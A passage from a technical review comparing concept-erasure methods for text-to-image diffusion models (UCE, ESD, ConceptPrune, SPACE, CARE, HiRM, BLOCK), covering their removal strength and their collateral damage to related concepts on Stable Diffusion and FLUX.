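The first two columns come from T2I-CompBench++ and the last two from GenEval. UCE left the original model's counting and colour scores almost unchanged, but its score for drawing two requested objects together fell by about a quarter and its score for spatial relations by a fifth. Its average over all eight skills in T2I-CompBench++ rose slightly, from 0.321 to 0.324, because higher scores for shape and texture offset the spatial loss. RECE's extra rounds of editing caused larger losses, mainly in colour and texture.

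Among the fine-tuning methods, SPM did almost no harm, ESD and MACE did moderate harm, and SalUn did severe harm. EraseDiff and Scissorhands drew even a single requested object in at most 6% of images. SalUn and Scissorhands often produced repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls. AdvUnlearn tended to leave out the first object when a prompt named several.

Some percentage losses in the study look worse than they are. UCE's score for position on GenEval fell by 38.5%, but the original model placed objects correctly in only 3.3% of images, and the reported percentages are consistent with a drop from 13 correct images to 8. The two benchmarks also gave different results for AdvUnlearn, whose counting score fell by half on T2I-CompBench++ and by 8% on GenEval.

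The checkers in Saha and colleagues' hierarchy test were probably lenient about attributes. They accepted 92% of the unedited model's images for prompts that often asked for a colour, a size and a material, but the same model gave a single object the right colour in 71% of GenEval's images.

Komaei Koma and colleagues had ChatGPT remove the nudity from 200 prompts that produce it, so that "a naked man" became "a man". The rewritten prompts test the benign concepts closest to the one being removed. A score that uses question answering to measure how well images match these prompts fell from 0.273 to 0.268 with UCE, 0.248 with ESD, 0.240 with RECE, 0.173 with MACE, 0.097 with AdvUnlearn and 0.070 with SalUn.

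They conclude that strong removal usually damages composition, and that methods which avoid the damage often fail to remove the concept. Some methods don't fit this pattern well. ACE, another of the 17 methods, removed nudity from 99.5% of images with no loss in its average score on either benchmark, although its score for spatial relations fell by 31%. UCE removed nudity from 93.5%, as much as ESD and more than MACE, and damaged composition less than either. UCE's developers reported only a 49% reduction, so the 200 prompts may have suited it.

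### Other painters after Van Gogh

None of these three studies tested ConceptPrune, but Li, Liu and colleagues did in an experiment on artistic styles. They removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then generated images in the styles of Monet, Picasso, Dalí, Munch and Warhol, using 100 prompts for each. They used an artist classifier to check whether each image showed the requested style.

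| | Van Gogh's style not detected | Other painters' styles not detected | CLIP score, other painters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.0% | 6.2% | 31.54 |
| UCE | 43.5% | 12.8% | 31.10 |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5% | 39.2% | 28.44 |
| ESD | 90.0% | 37.0% | 29.05 |
| AdvUnlearn | 92.0% | 27.2% | 29.93 |
| CeFlune | 100.0% | 22.8% | 24.93 |

ConceptPrune removed less of Van Gogh's style than ESD or AdvUnlearn did, and it damaged the other painters' styles more. The true damage may be larger for every method, because the classifier counted a style as present if the artist was among its top ten predictions. The classifier also doesn't measure how well images match their prompts. CeFlune's images kept the other styles more often than ConceptPrune's did, but they matched their prompts much less well.

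These results conflict with Chavhan and colleagues' claim that ConceptPrune causes minimal degradation in similar styles. They relied only on CLIP scores, which can be high when an image shows the right subject in the wrong style. Li, Liu and colleagues ran a better test because they checked for the style itself and included the unedited model. Even CLIP scores fell by 3.1 points with ConceptPrune in their test, compared with 0.4 with UCE. However, they erased only one artist and were comparing ConceptPrune with their own method.

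ConceptPrune's prompt pairs are a likely cause of the damage to other painters' styles, as they may have been for the lost dog breeds. Features for brushstrokes or painting in general will be more active for "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" than for "a cat", so ConceptPrune can delete weights that the model needs for every painter's style.

### Is UCE gentle or not?

UCE has little effect on other painters' styles partly because it removes Van Gogh only weakly. But it also did less damage to other styles relative to how much of Van Gogh it removed. Compared with the unedited model, it made the other styles undetectable in an extra 6.6% of images while removing Van Gogh from 43.5%, a ratio of 0.15. The ratio was 0.23 for AdvUnlearn, 0.34 for ESD and 0.44 for ConceptPrune. Damage may grow faster than removal, though, so a stronger version of UCE might not keep this ratio.

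The comparison that Moon and colleagues made for CASE points the other way, since UCE kept only 14% recognition of other painters' styles there. Their detector was stricter, recognising the requested style in only 64% of the unedited model's images. Dividing each method's score by the unedited model's score in the same test removes much of this difference:

| Recognition of other painters, relative to the unedited model | EraseBench | Li, Liu and colleagues | Moon and colleagues |
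|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 88% | 93% | 22% |
| ESD | 58% | 67% | 64% |
| MACE | 71% | – | 71% |
| Receler | 33% | – | 45% |

ESD's results are roughly the same in all three tests, and MACE's figure is the same in the two that included it. Only UCE's result changes completely, so a stricter detector can't be the main cause. UCE's result also differs from the rest of Moon and colleagues' data, where UCE kept 73% of the unedited model's score for other characters and 76% for other celebrities, more than ESD, Receler or MACE did.

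The cause is therefore probably specific to how UCE was set up for artists in that test, possibly the phrase that defined the target. UCE edits the last token of a name, so a phrase ending in "style" or "painting" would redirect a word shared by prompts for every painter. That would also explain why the edit damaged the other painters' styles more than the targets', but the published results don't confirm it. EraseBench and the Van Gogh test both suggest that UCE does limited harm to neighbouring styles when it runs as intended.

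### What neighbours share with the target

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, attribute this damage to structure that the target shares with neighbouring concepts, such as the outlines of cartoon characters, the brushwork of painters, or the general form of a face. An edit that removes the target's whole direction also removes this shared structure. Zhang and colleagues' theorem on preserved concepts describes the same overlap between text embeddings.

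Their method, CARE, works during generation and leaves the weights unchanged. It records the value vector $t$ that cross-attention produces for the target, and the value vectors of $M$ concepts to keep, which form the rows of a matrix $B$. It then computes a new direction:

$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^TB + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t$$

The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that the kept concepts also use. CARE subtracts each value vector's component along $d$ instead of along $t$. A gate weakens the subtraction when the vector barely resembles the target. The weight $\gamma$ sets the balance, with larger values giving stronger removal. UCE's formula for one target uses a direction of the same form, computed from text embeddings, to set how far it shifts each word.

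Suppose the target's value is $(1, 0)$ and the kept concept's value is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Removing the target's own direction would shift the kept concept by 0.6 and leave nothing of the target. With $\gamma = 0.5$, which Upman and colleagues use in their main tests, the removed direction $d$ is $(1.52, -0.64)$. The kept concept then shifts by 0.24, but 39% of the target's length remains.

The CARE paper reports the FID for benign concepts (lower is better) after removing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its figures for the older methods are copied from the paper on AdaVD, the generation-time method that CARE builds on.

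| | Mickey Mouse | SpongeBob | Pikachu | Dog | Legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 118.0 | 111.9 | 82.0 | 43.3 | 66.0 |
| Concept Ablation | 38.4 | 41.6 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 27.4 |
| SPM | 33.1 | 34.7 | 23.9 | 19.6 | 18.3 |
| AdaVD | 5.7 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| CARE | 4.4 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

With the three methods that train the model or add trained parts to it, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob changed most, as the shared-structure account predicts. CARE preserved every benign concept better than AdaVD, though AdaVD had already achieved most of the improvement. Protecting shared structure had a drawback when Upman and colleagues removed Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, because more of Mickey Mouse survived with CARE than with AdaVD. The CLIP score for Mickey Mouse fell from 26.6 to 22.6 with CARE and to 19.9 with AdaVD.

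### Why everyday captions miss the damage

In several of the tests above, the FID or CLIP score on COCO captions barely changed or even improved, while the edited models became much worse at generating closely related concepts.

| Edit | Tested by | On COCO captions | On benign neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE, artistic styles | Moon and colleagues | FID from 13.2 to 13.5 | Other styles recognised: from 63.6% to 14.0% |
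| MACE, characters | Moon and colleagues | FID from 13.2 to 12.9 | Other characters recognised: from 66.3% to 33.7% |
| AdvUnlearn, nudity | Komaei Koma and colleagues | FID from 17.9 to 18.5 | Score on rewritten prompts: from 0.273 to 0.097 |
| ConceptPrune, Van Gogh | Li, Liu and colleagues | CLIP score from 25.8 to 26.0 | Other painters' styles detected: from 93.8% to 60.8% |

Even if UCE was set up wrongly in that test, the first row still shows that an edit can destroy most of the other painters' styles with almost no effect on FID.

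The simplest reason is that few COCO captions mention a painter, a cartoon character or a lynx. Suppose one caption in a hundred names a damaged concept, and the CLIP score for those captions falls from 31 to 21. The average over all captions then falls by only 0.1, which is less than it might vary between two sets of random starting noise in a small test. ConceptPrune's apparent gain was measured on only 200 captions. On 30,000 captions, Chavhan and colleagues had found that their pruned models lost 1.4 points.

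The FID also does not account for which prompt produced which image. If a model draws a tiger when the user asks for a lynx, the result is still a plausible photograph of an animal, and the set as a whole looks much as it did before. The FID is usually measured against real photographs, which are already some distance from the original model's output, so an edit can change the images a great deal without moving them any further from the photographs.

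The CLIP score depends on the prompt, but it mostly reflects whether the right things appear somewhere in the image. An image with a wooden bird and no bench, or with a brown banana and a green dog, still matches enough of the prompt that its score drops little. Detecting this kind of damage requires prompts about concepts close to the target, a separate question about each object and attribute, and the unedited model's results on the same prompts for comparison.

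## Do the methods carry over to larger and newer models?

Most of the evidence on closed-form editing and pruning comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. Li, Liu and colleagues checked which models were covered by the papers or official code of 22 earlier erasure methods. Nineteen methods covered the first version of Stable Diffusion, five covered Stable Diffusion XL, five FLUX and only one Stable Diffusion 3.

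Stable Diffusion XL keeps cross-attention, so a developer can apply the existing formulas to it, although its matrices have many more weights. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX process text and image together and have no separate cross-attention layer, so the developer must first decide where to edit.

### UCE on Stable Diffusion XL

The key and value matrices hold 19 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in XL, according to Novello and Tonello. After they used UCE to redirect Van Gogh to "art" in XL, CLIP still recognised his style in 86% of the images, down from 100%. With SPEED, the figure was 92%. Novello and Tonello attribute the weak erasure to the number of weights, arguing that information about a concept spreads over large and redundant matrices.

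This explanation is probably incomplete. UCE's formula finds the exact minimum of its loss for every matrix and solves each row separately, so a matrix with more rows is no harder to edit. XL also receives a vector that summarises the whole prompt and bypasses the key and value matrices, so even a perfect edit to those matrices wouldn't stop information about Van Gogh from reaching the model. Fine-tuning may also work less well on XL. Li, Liu and colleagues' CeFlune had an average erasure rate of 96.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 74.6% on XL.

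### How SPACE makes the matrices sparse

Novello and Tonello's remedy is SPACE, which edits the key and value matrices and sets most of their weights to zero at the same time. It keeps UCE's loss, $L_{\text{UCE}}$, and adds the absolute size of every weight:

$$\min_W \; L_{\text{UCE}}(W) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|$$

The added term is an L1 penalty, which pulls each weight toward zero, whereas UCE's general penalty pulls it toward its old value. The L1 pull stays equally strong as the weight shrinks, so many weights end at exactly zero. A penalty on squared weights would rarely do this, because its pull fades near zero.

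The absolute value has no derivative at zero, so the new loss has no one-step solution. SPACE instead repeats an update with two parts. It first takes a gradient step on UCE's loss, $A = W - \gamma\,\nabla L_{\text{UCE}}(W)$. This gradient has a simple formula, so the step needs no images and no backpropagation through the model. SPACE then applies the shrinkage operator to every entry $a$ of the result:

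$$T_\alpha(a) = \text{sign}(a)\,\max(|a| - \alpha,\, 0), \qquad \alpha = \lambda\gamma$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, for example, a row of four weights changes as follows:

$$(0.030,\; -0.020,\; 0.008,\; -0.004) \;\to\; (0.020,\; -0.010,\; 0,\; 0)$$

Two weights become zero and the others move closer to zero. Each round also carries over part of the previous round's change to speed up convergence. The default is 1,000 rounds. The loss has a single minimum, so the procedure approaches the same matrix every time. Each round is computed in closed form, but the full edit is iterative.

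The penalty itself does not depend on the target. If the user listed no concepts at all, and the general penalty had a weight of 1, SPACE would delete every weight smaller than $\lambda/2$ and shrink the rest by that amount. At $\lambda = 0.0225$, the setting for artistic styles, the cutoff is about 0.011. The earlier two-number example shows the same effect. With $\lambda = 1$ and no preserve set, SPACE's matrix is exactly half of TIME's:

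$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 0\\ 0.25 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The output for every word is half as large as under TIME, even for words unrelated to the target. SPACE therefore relies on the preserve set and the general penalty to protect benign concepts.

On XL, SPACE sets 80% to 90% of the key and value weights to zero. The share is about 10 percentage points higher in the middle block of the U-Net than in the other blocks. When SPACE removes Van Gogh, the edited matrices take up 188 MB in compressed form, compared with 630 MB for UCE's. A service that keeps a different edit for each user could store and exchange these smaller files, but generating images takes as much memory as before. The edit itself takes less than two minutes on a consumer graphics card, compared with 17 minutes for Concept Ablation.

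### What SPACE does to Van Gogh and Picasso

Novello and Tonello removed Van Gogh from XL and used CLIP to check whether images in his style and other styles were still recognisable.

| | Van Gogh (removed) | Monet | Picasso | Warhol | Hokusai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| UCE | 86% | 94% | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| SPEED | 92% | 94% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
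| Concept Ablation | 76% | 88% | 82% | 92% | 100% |
| SPACE | 72% | 88% | 58% | 74% | 100% |

SPACE removed more of Van Gogh's style than the other methods did, but it damaged Picasso's style even more. Recognition fell by 28 points for Van Gogh and 42 points for Picasso. CLIP scores also fell less for Van Gogh (from 33.8 to 30.0) than for Picasso (from 34.1 to 27.9). These figures are hard to reconcile with Novello and Tonello's conclusion that SPACE offers the best balance between erasure and preservation. Concept Ablation left recognition of Van Gogh only four points higher than SPACE did, and it did much less damage to Picasso and Warhol.

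The damage also varies in a way that the number of targets does not explain. When SPACE removed Van Gogh and Monet together, CLIP recognised Picasso in 92% of images. The preserve set may matter. In a related experiment on Van Gogh, it contained only Monet and Dalí, which would have left Picasso without explicit protection.

Two further experiments tested whether sparsity is responsible for the stronger removal. Without the L1 penalty, 1,000 rounds of updates produced images close to UCE's, so repetition alone does not help. Increasing the weight of UCE's erasure term gradually ruined the images without removing the style cleanly. Sparsity is therefore responsible for the stronger removal, but these experiments don't establish how much of the effect is specific to Van Gogh. One could test that by making the matrices equally sparse without specifying a target.

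The matrices reach their final sparsity early, and stopping then gives low scores for Monet and Dalí. Further rounds improve those scores by adjusting the remaining weights, much as engineers retrain a network after pruning it.

SPACE looks better at removing nudity. On 142 I2P prompts, it cut the number of XL images with exposed body parts from 61 to 16, while SPEED cut it to 51, UCE to 37 and RECE to 23. Part of this lead may come from the wording of the edit. Novello and Tonello redirected "nude woman" to "woman with clothes" for SPACE but kept "nudity" as the target for UCE, which did worse with the more specific phrases. On Juggernaut-XL, a model derived from XL, raising $\lambda$ from 0.025 to 0.04 cut the number of these images from 48 to 19 but nearly tripled a measure of how much images for other prompts changed.

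### Activation-based edits on XL and FLUX

Moon and colleagues developed CASE, which builds its edit from the model's activations. They compared it with an edit built from text embeddings, using characters such as Pikachu in XL and FLUX.1-dev. They generated 1,000 images per concept and varied the threshold that sets how many directions the edit removes.

The text-based edit left the target about as common as in the original model over much of the range. The activation-based edit removed considerably more on FLUX, and on XL it removed more as the threshold rose. The other characters remained fairly recognisable, even though this test used no retain set. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, also without a retain set, both edits had removed Pikachu almost completely but badly damaged the other characters. The same recipe evidently changes a larger model much less, so both the target and the benign concepts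 survive better.

The test covered only characters. Moon and colleagues describe CASE as an edit to cross-attention but do not specify which weights it changes in FLUX. Anyone repeating the edit on Stable Diffusion 3 would have to choose which weights to change again.

### Older methods on Stable Diffusion 3

With joint attention, a closed-form formula has no fixed text embedding to work with after the first block. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also use flow matching, where the network predicts a direction from noise toward an image instead of the noise. This affects fine-tuning losses that use the noise prediction, such as ESD's, more than it affects edits to a single matrix.

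Li, Liu and colleagues adapted UCE, ConceptPrune, ESD and SalUn to Stable Diffusion 3 and repeated their test on nudity, Van Gogh and four objects. The table gives averages over the six targets, with CLIP scores on everyday captions.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.4: erasure rate | CLIP score | Stable Diffusion 3: erasure rate | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 14.2% | 25.8 | 31.4% | 25.4 |
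| UCE | 68.7% | 25.7 | 35.1% | 25.4 |
| ESD | 86.0% | 25.0 | 95.8% | 21.4 |
| SalUn | 86.7% | 25.5 | 92.8% | 25.8 |
| ConceptPrune | 88.2% | 25.6 | 97.8% | 15.2 |
| CeFlune | 96.8% | 24.6 | 96.8% | 24.8 |

The unedited Stable Diffusion 3 already had an erasure rate of 31.4%, partly because Li, Liu and colleagues chose prompts that worked reliably on version 1.4. UCE raised the rate by less than four percentage points, and the rate for garbage trucks stayed at 10.0%.

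ConceptPrune has the highest erasure rate in the table, but pruning left the model unusable. Its CLIP score fell to between 14.2 and 15.8 for all six targets, which means the images had little to do with their captions. ESD had the same problem with some targets. Removing Van Gogh lowered its score to 14.5, but removing nudity left the score unchanged. Only SalUn and CeFlune, which both train selected weights, removed concepts strongly while keeping the score stable.

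These results may be due to the adaptations as much as to the methods. Chavhan and colleagues developed ConceptPrune on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tuned its cutoff and ten denoising steps for the older models, so the new architecture may need other values. Li, Liu and colleagues list no version of it for XL, so there is no result from its developers on a larger model to compare with. Pruning can work in a transformer, since the learned mask in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* removed most nudity from FLUX.1-schnell with little change in FID. However, that mask came from gradient training rather than from ranking activations.

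### Moving the edit to the embedding layer

An edit can still have a fixed input if it is made before the words interact. Zhang and colleagues applied Double Projections and UCE to the embedding layers of FLUX's text encoders, where each token has the same vector in every sentence.

Double Projections and UCE were each used to remove the ten object classes from the earlier tests, one at a time. A classifier still recognised the target in 1.0% of images with Double Projections and 23.9% with UCE, compared with 90.6% for the unedited model. UCE removed five classes completely but left golf balls in 76% of images, gas pumps in 73% and churches in 63%. Recognition of the other nine classes fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points with Double Projections and 2.2 with UCE. The paper's discussion gives this last figure as 23.9%, but in the results table 23.9% is the share of images in which the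 target was still recognised.

This kind of edit is close to replacing a word in the prompt. It should work well for "golf ball" but is unlikely to affect a synonym that has its own token. It also changes FLUX's text encoder, not the part that generates the image, so anyone who can load the original encoder can undo it.

### HiRM and other edits to the text encoder

Diff-QuickFix, a closed-form method, edits deeper inside the text encoder. It changes one matrix in the first block of CLIP's encoder, because earlier experiments had traced visual attributes to that block. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) found that Diff-QuickFix works well for styles and objects but damages ordinary images when the target is nudity. They say this happens because the first block holds basic features that many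 concepts share, and a word's full meaning forms only in the last block.

Their own method, HiRM, changes weights in the first block but measures success at the last one. For prompts with the target, it minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t - s\,r_t\|^2$$

where $h_t$ is the final vector for token $t$, $r_t$ is a random vector of length one and $s$ sets the strength. A second version replaces the random vector with the final vector for a broader concept, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. HiRM uses gradient descent, so it belongs with light fine-tuning and not with closed-form editing. It needs only 1.6 GB of memory because it never runs the image model.

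FLUX also uses a CLIP encoder, so Lee and colleagues could insert the edited encoder without further training. They tested nudity removal with ordinary I2P prompts and with hostile prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a tool that searches for wordings to bring back a removed concept.

| Nudity on FLUX.1-dev | I2P prompts | Hostile prompts | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.5% | 88.4% | 0.308 |
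| Diff-QuickFix | 4.4% | 57.9% | 0.306 |
| UCE | 3.3% | 65.3% | 0.309 |
| HiRM | 3.2% | 37.9% | 0.308 |
| ESD | 2.9% | 41.1% | 0.307 |
| Concept Ablation | 1.8% | 11.6% | 0.302 |
| ESD and HiRM together | 2.5% | 12.6% | 0.306 |

HiRM removed about as much as UCE under ordinary prompts and more under adversarial ones, but over a third of the adversarial prompts still produced the concept. FLUX also encodes the prompt with T5, a second encoder that HiRM leaves unchanged and that probably carries much of the concept. Stable Diffusion 3 uses T5 too, and HiRM had almost no effect on it. In Li, Liu and colleagues' test, the average erasure rate was 35.2% with HiRM and 31.4% without it.

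HiRM is more useful when combined with an edit to the image model. Adding it to ESD cut the success rate of hostile prompts on FLUX from 41.1% to 12.6% and barely changed the CLIP score. Closed-form edits may combine less well with HiRM because they depend on the exact embeddings the encoder produces. Lee and colleagues paired an encoder that HiRM had edited to remove nudity with a U-Net that SPEED had edited to remove 50 celebrities. Recognition of the preserved celebrities fell from 88.5% to 79.3%, possibly because the new encoder no longer produced the vectors SPEED had protected.

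### Replacing the layer between text and image

Kumar and colleagues edit the layer that carries the text encoder's output into the image model. Swapping in another text encoder does not undo this edit. Their method, BLOCK, first replaces the layer with a transcoder, a small network trained to give the same output using many separate features, only 32 of which are active for any input.

To remove a concept, BLOCK pairs each feature that is active for the concept's tokens with a feature that is active for the empty prompt. It then rewrites the output weights so that the concept gives the empty prompt's output. For example, if the concept activates feature A at strength 2 and the empty prompt activates feature B at strength 1, BLOCK replaces A's output vector with half of B's, so that both contribute the same output. The rewriting uses only a formula and takes about a second. However, it also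 changes the output for any benign word that activates feature A.

Testing these models required a new style detector. The classifier from UnlearnCanvas, a standard benchmark for erasing styles and objects, was trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it recognised the intended style in only 4% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 2% from FLUX. Kumar and colleagues instead used a vision-language model, which detected the style in 84 of the 89 images where two human raters both saw it. It recognised the requested style in only 31.8% of the unedited FLUX model's images, so FLUX has a style erasure rate of 68.2% before any editing.

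| | Stable Diffusion 3.5: styles erased | Objects erased | Other objects recognised | FLUX: styles erased | Objects erased | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.9% | 5.7% | 94.3% | 68.2% | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| UCE | 61.8% | 84.5% | 82.2% | 67.4% | 87.5% | 82.3% |
| BLOCK | 69.6% | 68.0% | 93.0% | 88.6% | 93.2% | 96.6% |

UCE removed no measurable amount of style from FLUX, where it scored 67.4% against the unedited baseline. It removed most objects from both FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and more than BLOCK did from Stable Diffusion 3.5, but recognition of other objects fell by about 12 points. With BLOCK, that drop was close to zero. BLOCK also outperformed UCE on both versions of Infinity, a model that builds an image from coarse to fine instead of removing noise.

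UCE's strong results for objects here conflict with its near failure on Stable Diffusion 3 in Li, Liu and colleagues' test. Its results for nudity on FLUX also differ between studies. Kumar and colleagues found that UCE cut detections on I2P prompts from 605 to 173, a drop of 71%, while Lee and colleagues measured a drop of only 27%. The teams use the same formula, but to apply it to a transformer each has to choose the layer, the tokens and the anchor. "UCE" therefore refers to several different edits on these models, and the failure of one is weak evidence about the others.

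BLOCK's main drawback is its setup time. Training the transcoder takes about 100 minutes for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 90 for FLUX, while UCE needs only five seconds of preparation. A developer has to train the transcoder only once per model, but the new layer also adds about half a second to the generation of every image. When Kumar and colleagues trained the transcoder on five styles, it erased those styles at a rate of 71.2% but five unseen styles at only 52.6%, so a developer who expects varied removal requests would need broad training data.
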